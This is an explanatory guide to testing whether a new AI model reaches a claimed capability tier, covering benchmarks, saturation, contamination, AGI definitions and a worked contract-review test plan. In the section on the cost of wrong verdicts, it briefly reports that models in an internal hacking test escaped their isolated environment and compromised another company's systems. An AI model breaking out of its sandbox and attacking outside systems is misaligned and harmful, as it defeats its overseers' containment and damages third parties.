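# How to measure whether a new AI model reaches a stated capability tier

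## What a capability tier is and what a claim about one asserts

A capability tier is a named level of ability that someone claims for an artificial intelligence model. Examples include "frontier", "PhD-level", "as good as Claude Opus 5.5", and the "High" risk level in a company's safety rules. Developers announce tiers when they release models, and customers and governments act on them, often without a stated test that could show the label is wrong. Judging whether a new model has reached a tier requires knowing what the label compares it with and how good the tests are.

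### How a model is made and tested

A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts text from an enormous collection, and its internal numbers are adjusted to reduce its errors. Its average error on text held back from training is the pretraining loss; perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Two models with the same loss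 can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do. This omission matters more each year. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report, improvements increasingly come from work done after pretraining.

Evaluators test the finished model on benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some "phenomenon" of interest. In its example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The score is usually the share of items a model gets right. The grader, which applies the metric, may be a short program, a person or a second model.

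Many newer benchmarks test models as agents that use tools to work through long tasks. This requires a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test from Cognition, sets 132 tasks in real open-source software projects and grades each attempt on whether a project maintainer would accept the change. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, runs each task three times in its own scaffold. The resulting score applies to the model with a particular scaffold, effort setting and grader. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses the word "evaluation" only for the whole process, which includes the benchmark, the test conditions and the grading.

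### Four ways a score can mislead

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer separate them. MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, is now saturated. Leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93% on it, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the practical ceiling at about 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

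Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall answers instead of working them out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new tasks. Evaluators usually guard against this with a private test set, which they never publish.

A drop in rank can suggest contamination without proving it. In October 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. Artificial Analysis then rebuilt the index so that 60% of it rested on private tests or held-out answers, and the model fell to ninth. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) presents the rebuild as a move against developers who train on old test questions, but also cites the physicist Stephen Hsu, who thinks Chinese labs have simply not prioritised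 mathematics and science. The detailed scores partly support Hsu. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by the most on Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of research tasks, and on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of an older academic exam, where memorised questions should have helped. Because Artificial Analysis changed the subjects tested at the same time as it made more of the index private, the fall in rank does not show which explanation is right.

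Elicitation is the effort an evaluator puts into prompts, tools, computing budget and training to bring out what a model can do. If that effort is too small, a low score may reflect the set-up rather than the model. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 on the rebuilt index at its low effort setting and at 58 at its maximum setting, which cost ten times as much per task.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A model can score well on medical exam questions and still be poor at treating patients. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

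### What anchors a tier

A tier label describes a model by reference to one of four things: another model, people, a possible harm, or a measured quantity. The evidence that would confirm or refute the label depends on which of these it uses.

The most common capability claim in product announcements compares the new model with another model. In September 2026, Anthropic told customers in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the new model "performs at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work". Testing this claim requires scores for both models on the same tasks under the same conditions. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a later model, includes some of these scores. Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 by 45.5% to 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0 and by 67.7% to 65.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test. It trails only on one score for office work,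 by 61.2% to 61.5%. These results support the claim, though Anthropic chose the tests. The claim would be false if Opus 5.5 fell clearly short on more than half of the tasks on a list that buyer and seller had agreed on in advance. No such list exists, and a buyer whose own work falls outside "most" learns nothing from the claim.

A loosely worded claim is harder to refute. Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* in July 2026 that Opus 5 "comes close to the frontier intelligence of Claude Fable 5", and no score could contradict that until someone defines "close". Anthropic was more exact about hacking ability. It ranked Opus 5 above Opus 4.8 and below Mythos 5, and said Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5 mainly in exploiting software vulnerabilities, where it was substantially behind. A new test of the three models could refute that claim.

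Labels anchored to people range from "PhD-level" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes as AI that can learn and reason like humans. The same article quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who suggested that people will one day date the creation of AGI to about the time of GPT-6 Astra, and perhaps to that model. Independent researchers and benchmark makers objected that the model's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. Neither side has named the people, the tasks or the conditions, so the dispute cannot be settled. A human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group on the same tasks as the model, would settle it. Such comparisons exist for narrower claims. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in 2025 that leading models had surpassed expert baselines on a variety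 of biology and chemistry tests. "PhD-level" could rest on similar evidence, but Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions often cited in support of the label, from its index in September because models had saturated it.

A safety threshold is a capability tier defined by potential harm, at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. One example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A high score in biology would not establish that a model has this ability. The method in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is for evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources the actor already has, and then to measure how much of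 what the actor still lacks the model provides. In practice, this means comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

Whether a model appears to reach a tier can depend on which outcome a study measures. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus than non-experts with only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage procedure. This evidence supported the claim "helps novices plan" but not "helps novices produce". Companies' own assessments have changed for current models. Anthropic now describes Fable 5.2 as advanced enough in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry that people could misuse it for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons, and restricts its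 answers in those areas.

The remaining anchor is a number, such as the amount of computing used in training, the pretraining loss or a score on an index. These claims are the easiest to check, but also the easiest to read too much into. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. When the firm published its rebuilt index in late October, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50. The count fell because the tests had changed, not because any model had lost ability. A claim of "above 50" is therefore true or false only for a stated version of the index, and what it implies about useful work is a separate question of construct validity. Some composite scales, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, are designed to stay comparable as their tests change.

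### Better, how much better, and good enough

People often use one label for three different questions: whether the new model is better than another, by how much, and whether it meets a fixed threshold. A model can be much better than another and still fall below the threshold.

A claim that one model is better than another needs to say at what. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering. A software firm and a law firm could therefore read the same ranking and be right to buy different models. Similarly, six different models shared the lead across the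 nine tests in the October index.

It is much easier to establish that one model is better than another than to establish how much better it is. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured as the time a skilled human needs to do the task. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models but that nobody could say how much better, because it had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

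That same wide interval lies entirely above four hours, so Opus 4.6 cleared a four-hour bar. The interval also includes eight hours, so the result for a bar set at a full working day was undecided. A model can also rank first and still miss a fixed bar. Fable 5.2 has the best FrontierCode score of the five models in Anthropic's table, at 49.1%, but a firm that had set its bar at 60% would have to reject all five.

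### Who needs the verdict, and what a mistake costs

An evaluator can wrongly conclude that a model has reached a tier (a false "yes") or that it has not (a false "no").

Both errors cost buyers money. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, gives the price of Opus 5.5 as $4 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $20 per million written; Fable 5.2 costs exactly double. A buyer who wrongly believes that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.2 gets faulty work and will probably notice, but one who wrongly believes that it falls short keeps paying twice the price and may never find out. The waste can be larger. On the October index, GPT-6.1 Sol came within four points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task. List prices are a poor guide to cost per task. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near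 Fable 5 performance* notes that Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40 percent more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same price per token.

Developers face the opposite incentives when the tier is a safety threshold, because a "yes" then costs them money. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first judged no existing safeguards sufficient for its Mythos model and gave access to only a handful of organisations, then released a public version with safeguards less than three months later. If that first judgement had been a false "yes", the company would have given up those months of sales for nothing. Safeguards also burden legitimate users, since Anthropic diverts many biology and cybersecurity questions to weaker models. A false "no" puts a dangerous model on general sale, and outsiders bear most of the harm. Outsiders can be harmed even before release.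 In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. The environment's designers had not allowed for models able to do this.

The same two errors affect regulators indirectly. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul, and many rules of this "if-then" form bind a company only once a model crosses a stated level. Open Philanthropy points out that such arrangements rely on accurate evaluations. After a false "no", the promised protection never starts, even though nobody has broken a rule. A false "yes" restricts a harmless model and gives companies a reason to distrust the next test.

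When a capability claim is wrong, forecasters carry the error into their projections. Someone who took the doubling from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6 as real would project a much faster trend than someone who attributed it to noise, and METR's data were not enough to determine who was right. The same difficulty applies to the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. That gap was 3 points on the old index and 12 on the new one, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. A forecaster who trusted the smaller figure would have expected open models to catch up almost immediately.

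## Turning a tier label into a statement that can be tested

Operationalisation means replacing a vague label with stated tasks, test conditions, a pass mark and a decision rule. A buyer or regulator can do this as well as the developer, and usually has more reason to. It has to happen before anyone sees the scores, because most labels can be read in a way that the model passes or in a way that it fails, and people who know the results tend to choose the reading that suits them.

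### A specification for contract review

Suppose a company's legal department uses a model, R, to review contracts from suppliers. A vendor offers a cheaper model, N, and says that it "reaches the level of R for contract review". The department cannot test this claim until it has made seven decisions. The table gives one reasonable set for this example.

| Decision | What the department writes down |
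|---|---|
| Kind of claim | N is as good as R, or nearly so. |
| Population of tasks | The 2,400 English-language supplier contracts of the past twelve months. For each, the model lists every clause that departs from the company's standard terms and drafts a replacement. |
| Comparator | R, in the exact version and effort setting now in use, run afresh on the same contracts as N. |
| Test conditions | The same instructions, documents and search tool for both models; at most $2 per contract; one try; no human corrections. |
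| Pass mark and margin | A review passes if it catches every serious departure and raises at most two false alarms. N's pass rate may be up to 5 percentage points below R's. |
| Decision rule | Test 400 contracts, drawn at random. "Reached" if the whole 95% confidence interval for N's pass rate minus R's lies above −5 points; "not reached" if all of it lies below −5; otherwise "undecided", and the department keeps R. |
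| Expiry | Six months after the test, or sooner if either model or the standard terms change. |

The kind of claim comes first because the other entries depend on it. The vendor compared N with another model, R, so the department needs results for R. If the vendor had said that N could review contracts without a lawyer, the department would instead need a fixed standard, such as the error rate of its own junior lawyers. Comparing N with R wouldn't test that claim, because R itself might not meet the standard.

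The population of tasks is the full set of cases to which the verdict will apply. "Contract review" could also include leases, merger agreements and contracts in German, but this test's result applies to none of them. The random draw matters because if the lawyers chose contracts they happened to remember, they would get an unusual set, and the pass rate might not apply to the rest. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% used only data that were easy to get. The review uses AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators, to show the danger of reusing existing material. Its questions use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with larger ones.

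The comparator has to be an exact version at an exact setting. The effort setting alone can change a score a lot, as it did for Claude Opus 5.5. The department also has to do its own run of R, because R's published scores come from different tasks and a different scaffold.

The number of tries is a test condition that is easy to overlook. If a model reviews a contract correctly 60% of the time, and its tries are independent, at least one of five tries will be correct about 99% of the time. The 99% figure doesn't help the legal department, because a lawyer would have to read all five reviews to find a good one. For a safety threshold in hacking, the chance of at least one success may be more relevant, because an attacker can keep trying and can often see at once whether an attempt worked.

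The wording of the pass mark can change the result as much as the choice of model. Suppose every contract contains 20 serious departures and a model misses one in each. It finds 95% of the departures, but none of its reviews pass if a pass requires finding all 20. The department chose this strict rule because one missed liability clause could cost more than N would save. Two lawyers grade the reviews without knowing which model wrote them. The margin is the largest shortfall against R that the department will accept in return for the lower price.

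Suppose R passes 340 of the 400 contracts and N passes 334, so N trails by 1.5 points. If R alone passes 22 contracts and N alone passes 16, the confidence interval for N's score minus R's runs from about −4.5 to +1.5 points. All of it lies above −5, so N has reached R's level. If N passes only 328, the interval might run from −6.1 to +0.1. Because that interval includes −5, the verdict is "undecided" rather than a forced guess between "yes" and "no".

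Writing the rule down in advance also protects the department from choosing a favourable rule after seeing the results. There are many defensible ways to grade a contract review, and someone who tried several could report the favourable one in good faith. If each of five independent grading rules had a 5% chance of wrongly passing N, there would be a 23% chance that at least one did.

The expiry date is the entry people most often leave out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model and the software around it. The paper recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For the legal department, this means a new version of N starts with no verdict,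 even if the vendor keeps the name and the price.

### How forecasting questions have misfired

Forecasting sites have written specifications like this for years, because someone eventually has to decide how each question was answered. Their resolution criteria state what must happen, by when, and which source will be used to decide the answer. Their experience shows that criteria that look exact can still fail.

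In 2020 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question on when someone would announce the first "weakly general" AI system. To count, one system has to do four things:

- pass a conversation test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award in a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
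- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college admission exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- explore the whole of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The Loebner Prize held its last contest in 2019, so nobody can now meet the first criterion. The SAT criterion has aged even worse. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which almost certainly include more than ten SAT papers, and they rarely publish what the training data contains. A model can therefore be far better at mathematics than the criterion requires and still fail, or at least never be shown to pass. The limit on SAT papers was a sensible guard against contamination, but using an exam written after the model's training ended would have been just as good a guard, and anyone could have checked it.

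A test can also change while keeping its name, as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index did in October 2026. So a question about a score on such an index has to include the version.

A test specification needs to state when the test is void, just as forecasting sites can annul a question whose criteria have broken down. The legal department might declare its test void if the two lawyers disagreed on more than a fifth of the reviews. Unlike "undecided", which means that the test was too small, "void" means that the test was bad.

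### Labels that name an ability

The department can at least find examples of contract review in its files. "Strong reasoning" is what psychologists call a construct, an ability that nobody can observe directly. Someone has to choose tasks to represent it, and if they choose poorly, the score will be a poor measure of reasoning.

The review by Bean and colleagues, led from Oxford, is the best evidence on how well benchmark authors define and test what they want to measure. The team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts assessed the 445 benchmarks that remained after screening. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four benchmarks in ten had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) came with any evidence that the test measured what it was supposed to, and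 32.4% had a human baseline. Few used statistical tests, so many of the reported wins of one model over another could be luck, according to the Oxford team's summary of the review.

These percentages are approximate. For the 46 papers that two experts assessed, agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review covers conference papers up to 2024. It leaves out tests that companies publish on their own, including many of those in today's product announcements, so it doesn't show whether company tests are better or worse.

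Still, the review has direct lessons for anyone interpreting a label. One is to define the ability narrowly and write down what it excludes. Another is to test each part of a composite ability separately. In 61.2% of the benchmarks the ability was a composite, as when "agentic" skill includes recognising what a user wants and producing output in the right format. Bean and colleagues also warn against reading a score too broadly. They judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but citing it as evidence of "logical reasoning" goes too far. Even the narrower claim needs care, because models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination.

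Test scores can also be checked statistically. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out two conditions that a group of tests should meet if they all measure one ability. Their scores should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and they should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). For mathematical reasoning, models' results on MATH, FrontierMath and AIME should agree more closely with one another than with results on legal questions, for example. If they agree just as closely with results on tests of other abilities, the tests may be measuring general ability, in which case the scores don't support a label specific to mathematics.

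### Definitions of artificial general intelligence

AGI is the largest of the tier labels, and researchers have put serious work into making it measurable. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, replaced the single finish line with a grid. One side of the grid is generality. A "narrow" system handles a clearly scoped set of tasks, and a "general" one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other side is performance. Above "No AI", the levels run as follows:

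| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans |

At "Competent" and above, a model is compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, which is a much higher standard than the average of everyone alive.

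A general system must reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks, but Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or set the share that a system must pass, although they expect that share to be very high. They also leave open whether some tasks are compulsory and whether the people in the comparison may use tools. Their own ratings, which they call approximations, therefore rest on judgement. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI". At about the same time, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that such models already were AGI. The grid makes this dispute easier to understand. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave most weight to breadth, whereas Morris and colleagues also required the models to be reliably correct.

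It is much easier to refute a claim that a system has reached a level on this grid than to confirm it. Morris and colleagues consider it enough to refute the claim if testers find several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Confirming it would require a broad benchmark to which testers add new tasks over time, and Morris and colleagues did not propose one.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, supplies several of the missing details. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes private tasks for each faculty, checks by an independent third party, and a large human sample that works with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI system. The result for each faculty is the percentage of people the system outperforms.

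In the follow-up, Burnell and colleagues also propose a different comparison group, a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. On a chemistry problem, the 50th percentile of that group is far lower than the 50th percentile of chemists, so a "median human" result under the new scheme would not establish "Competent" under the old one. The whole scheme also can't be run yet because, as of March 2026, there were large gaps in the available tests of attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition.

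*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) goes further by scoring models. It defines AGI as matching or exceeding a well-educated adult in both the range and the strength of mental abilities. The score covers ten broad abilities, weighted at 10% each, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. A total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

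Much of this definition is precise. It specifies a reference group, a list of abilities, their weights and a threshold, and it excludes physical skills and economic value. But Hendrycks and colleagues supply task descriptions and example questions rather than a fixed set of test items, and they invite anyone to assess a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. Two careful assessors could therefore reach different totals for the same model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, rates the definition highly for specifying its reference group but notes that it is unclear whether a model qualifies if it can do the tasks only when a person prompts it.

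*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses "AGI" differently, for a level that requires a system to keep improving itself without human help across many kinds of test. Few well-educated adults would meet that standard. No one can check a claim that a model has reached "AGI" without knowing which definition the claim uses.

### "PhD-level" and "frontier"

"PhD-level" identifies a group of people but doesn't specify the field, the tasks, the tools, or whether the model should match a typical PhD holder or the best one.

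If the tasks are exam questions, models passed this bar some time ago. By August 2026, the best model score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, was 94.6%, compared with 81.2% for experts in the field. On the chemistry part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons, the best model scored 80.9% and experts scored 43.3%. But a PhD trains people to do research on a narrow subject, while these tests reward recall across a whole field, so a chemist who misses half the questions may still be excellent at the work laboratories hire chemists to do.

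A version worth testing would name one field and use real tasks from it. For example, the evaluator could collect research tasks that take a recent PhD graduate in organic chemistry about a week, give them to the model and to a sample of such graduates with the same software, and have senior chemists grade the results blind. "PhD-level in organic chemistry" would then mean that the model's work was at least as good as the median graduate's. The result would not show that the model is PhD-level in physics, and most announcements make broader claims than this test could support.

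"Frontier" depends on other models, and its meaning varies even more. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as general-purpose ones whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Their definition fixes the comparator and the margin, though the margin is unusual because it is a length of time. A model can lose the label without changing, because other models have improved.

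The definition doesn't specify how to measure performance, and the choice of measure can change the answer. The best open-weight model was much further behind the leader on the rebuilt Artificial Analysis index than on the old one, so converting the two gaps into months could easily give different verdicts. An evaluator also has to decide whether the state of the art includes unreleased models that companies use internally. If it does, outsiders cannot calculate the lag.

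A one-year margin makes sense for Brundage and colleagues, who wanted to decide whose systems need auditing. Missing a dangerous system would be worse than auditing a harmless one, so a broad definition is reasonable. The same margin would be a poor guide for buyers. When Anthropic wrote of the "frontier intelligence" of Claude Fable 5, customers presumably took this to mean close to the best available, and a model that only matched last year's leader would disappoint them.

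### "Significantly greater capabilities"

A label can enter a law before anyone has defined it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, outlines possible American legislation that includes speed limits on AI systems that help build their successors. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which developers could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models.

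The effect of the rule depends on which model's capabilities a new model must exceed, and at which tasks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate the delay if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work would arrive 3.5 to 5 months later. Lifland stresses that both figures are medians of wide distributions. If the rule covered only large jumps, the delays would presumably be shorter.

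A rule for large jumps would also need to specify carefully which earlier model a new one is compared with. Suppose "significantly greater" meant a gain of 10 points on an agreed scale, and each of a developer's new models improved on the previous one by 4. No model would ever have to wait if each were compared with its immediate predecessor. If the comparison were instead with the last model that had completed a waiting period, the third new model would have to wait because it would be 12 points ahead.

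Choosing a scale is harder. The rule is meant to slow AI that improves AI, so a test of research and engineering skill would fit better than a general index. Pretraining loss is another candidate, but Kaplan describes three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Until legislators settle these points, a developer and a regulator could read the same results and disagree in good faith about whether the wait had begun.

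### Why uneven ability defeats a single bar

The detailed results in *A Definition of AGI* suggest that a model's ability can vary widely between areas, although all of these labels assume it has a single level. GPT-5's score of 57% is an average that includes full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, 7 points out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

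*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging scores because exceptional ability in one area can hide a complete lack of ability in another. For example, a system that scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on memory storage averages 90%, the same as a system that scores 90% on all ten. The second system is likely to be far more useful for any job that lasts longer than a day.

People and models can rank in opposite orders on different tests, so choosing better weights would not solve the problem. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the reverse pattern. A single scale gives each test-taker one level of ability and each test one level of difficulty, so whoever ranks higher should do better on every test. Such a scale cannot represent a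 person who does better than a model on the puzzles but worse on the science questions.

In August 2026 a group of researchers therefore gave the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, a version with four. They added nine human baselines, which range from the average person to committees of experts. Their results for the best models at the time were:

| Axis | Best models compared with people |
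|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above all nine human baselines |
| Abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence") | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Long tasks with tools ("agentic capabilities") | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question-and-answer tests | Unknown, as nobody had run these tests on current models |

The best models of August 2026 were at, near or below "human level", depending on the axis and on which humans they were compared with.

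The opposite orderings are visible in the raw scores, but the exact positions on the four axes are much less certain. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and test. To get a stable answer, they had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of their ten runs produced a different solution, in which the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles. The human baselines for long tasks were based on a handful of measurements.

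Defenders of tier labels reasonably propose replacing the single number with a profile or setting a minimum on every axis. Burnell and colleagues chose the profile. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* describes the stricter option of setting minimums. Its scheme sorts tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and grants a level only if a system's worst result in each family clears that family's threshold, so a high score in one family cannot make up for a failure in another.

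Requiring a minimum score on every axis can be stricter than it sounds. Suppose a "human-level" system must beat the median person on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. If the ten faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would pass. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, only one person in eleven would pass, so most people would fall below "human level".

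Measurement error makes judging a system by its minimum score even harsher. Suppose a system truly meets all ten thresholds and each test has a 95% chance of confirming it. If the errors are independent, the system will pass all ten tests only about 60% of the time. An evaluator can correct for this with larger tests, but then has to pay for ten large tests instead of one. Using the minimum also hides progress. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero on their worst ability, although GPT-5's total score was more than twice as high.

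A profile avoids these problems, but someone still has to decide which weaknesses matter for the intended use. The legal department has no interest in abstract puzzles, so it can ignore most of a general profile and set extra minimums only where a failure would have serious consequences. The department might accept N if N's pass rate is within 5 points of R's overall and within 10 points on contracts that involve personal data. Testing the second condition would require more of those contracts than a random draw of 400 is likely to contain.

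## Checking which public benchmarks still carry information

Before building their own tests, evaluators can check which public benchmarks still carry information about a tier claim. They can start with saturation, because published scores reveal it in a few minutes. Finding faulty tasks takes days of reading, unless an auditor has already identified them. Contamination comes last because outsiders rarely have the training data needed to confirm it or rule it out.

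### Saturation

GPQA Diamond is a graduate-level science test with 198 four-option questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), the results page of a testing firm that no longer runs the benchmark, lists the top three models at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, so first and third place are about one and a half questions apart. The leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 94.1% when Artificial Analysis tested it, according to the benchmark catalogue labindex. The two testers' scores for this model therefore differ by 1.35 percentage points, more than the 0.75 points between first and third place.

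As on MMLU, wrong answer keys put the ceiling on GPQA Diamond below 100%. Labindex cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that runs and tracks benchmarks, that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. A model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed on the rest would average about 94% (92 points for the sound questions and 2 for lucky guesses), so the leading models have no room left to improve. A score well above such a ceiling is a warning that either the auditors counted too many faulty questions or the model has learned the key's wrong answers.

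The error rate also determines how large a lead must be to guarantee that some of it comes from sound questions. If 8% of questions are faulty, they can account for at most 8 points of a 10-point lead, so at least 2 points must come from sound questions. A 3-point lead could come entirely from faulty questions, where the right answer earns nothing. It might still reflect ability, but the scores alone are not enough to establish that.

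The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) because older academic tests had become too easy for models. Epoch AI describes it as 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. In the first results Scale AI published, every model got fewer than 10% of the questions right. The exam's paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), reports a best score of 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the gain comes from the test conditions, because that model had tools and the early ones did not.

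At 8%, HLE separated models almost as badly as a saturated test does, because nearly every model failed nearly every question. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as ability grows, and they separate models best in the middle of the range. With the leader at 74%, there is still room for higher scores, but it is unclear how much higher a better model could score. To make sure the questions were hard, HLE's organisers tested each one on leading models before accepting it. This filter also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because it counts a model's correct answer to them as a failure. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models can answer 90% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 5% of submissions to 34% of the exam. HLE's figures will differ, but any benchmark that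 selects for questions models fail has this problem.

HLE's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's account of its methods, now lists the original exam under "Legacy" and uses HLE-Diamond in the index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in the firm's October tests, almost the same as the 67.7% that Anthropic reported for it on the full exam. If the makers had removed only faulty questions, its score should have gone up. But they may have removed easy ones too, and the two testers may have used different conditions, so the similar scores do not show how many of the earlier failures were due to bad questions.

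A stricter scoring rule can recover some of the information a saturated test has lost. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries. When a model had to be right every time, across repeats and close variants of a question, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. Some of this spread comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 98% of the time gets four independent tries right 92% of the time, and one that is right 96% of the time does so 85% of the time. Faulty questions also distort scores more under the stricter rule, because one bad variant spoils the result for its whole group.

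In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, discusses why saturation is less alarming than it seems. Evaluators can still use a saturated test to refute a tier claim. For example, a new model that scores 70% on GPQA Diamond under normal conditions is not at the frontier in science, even if its developer claims it is.

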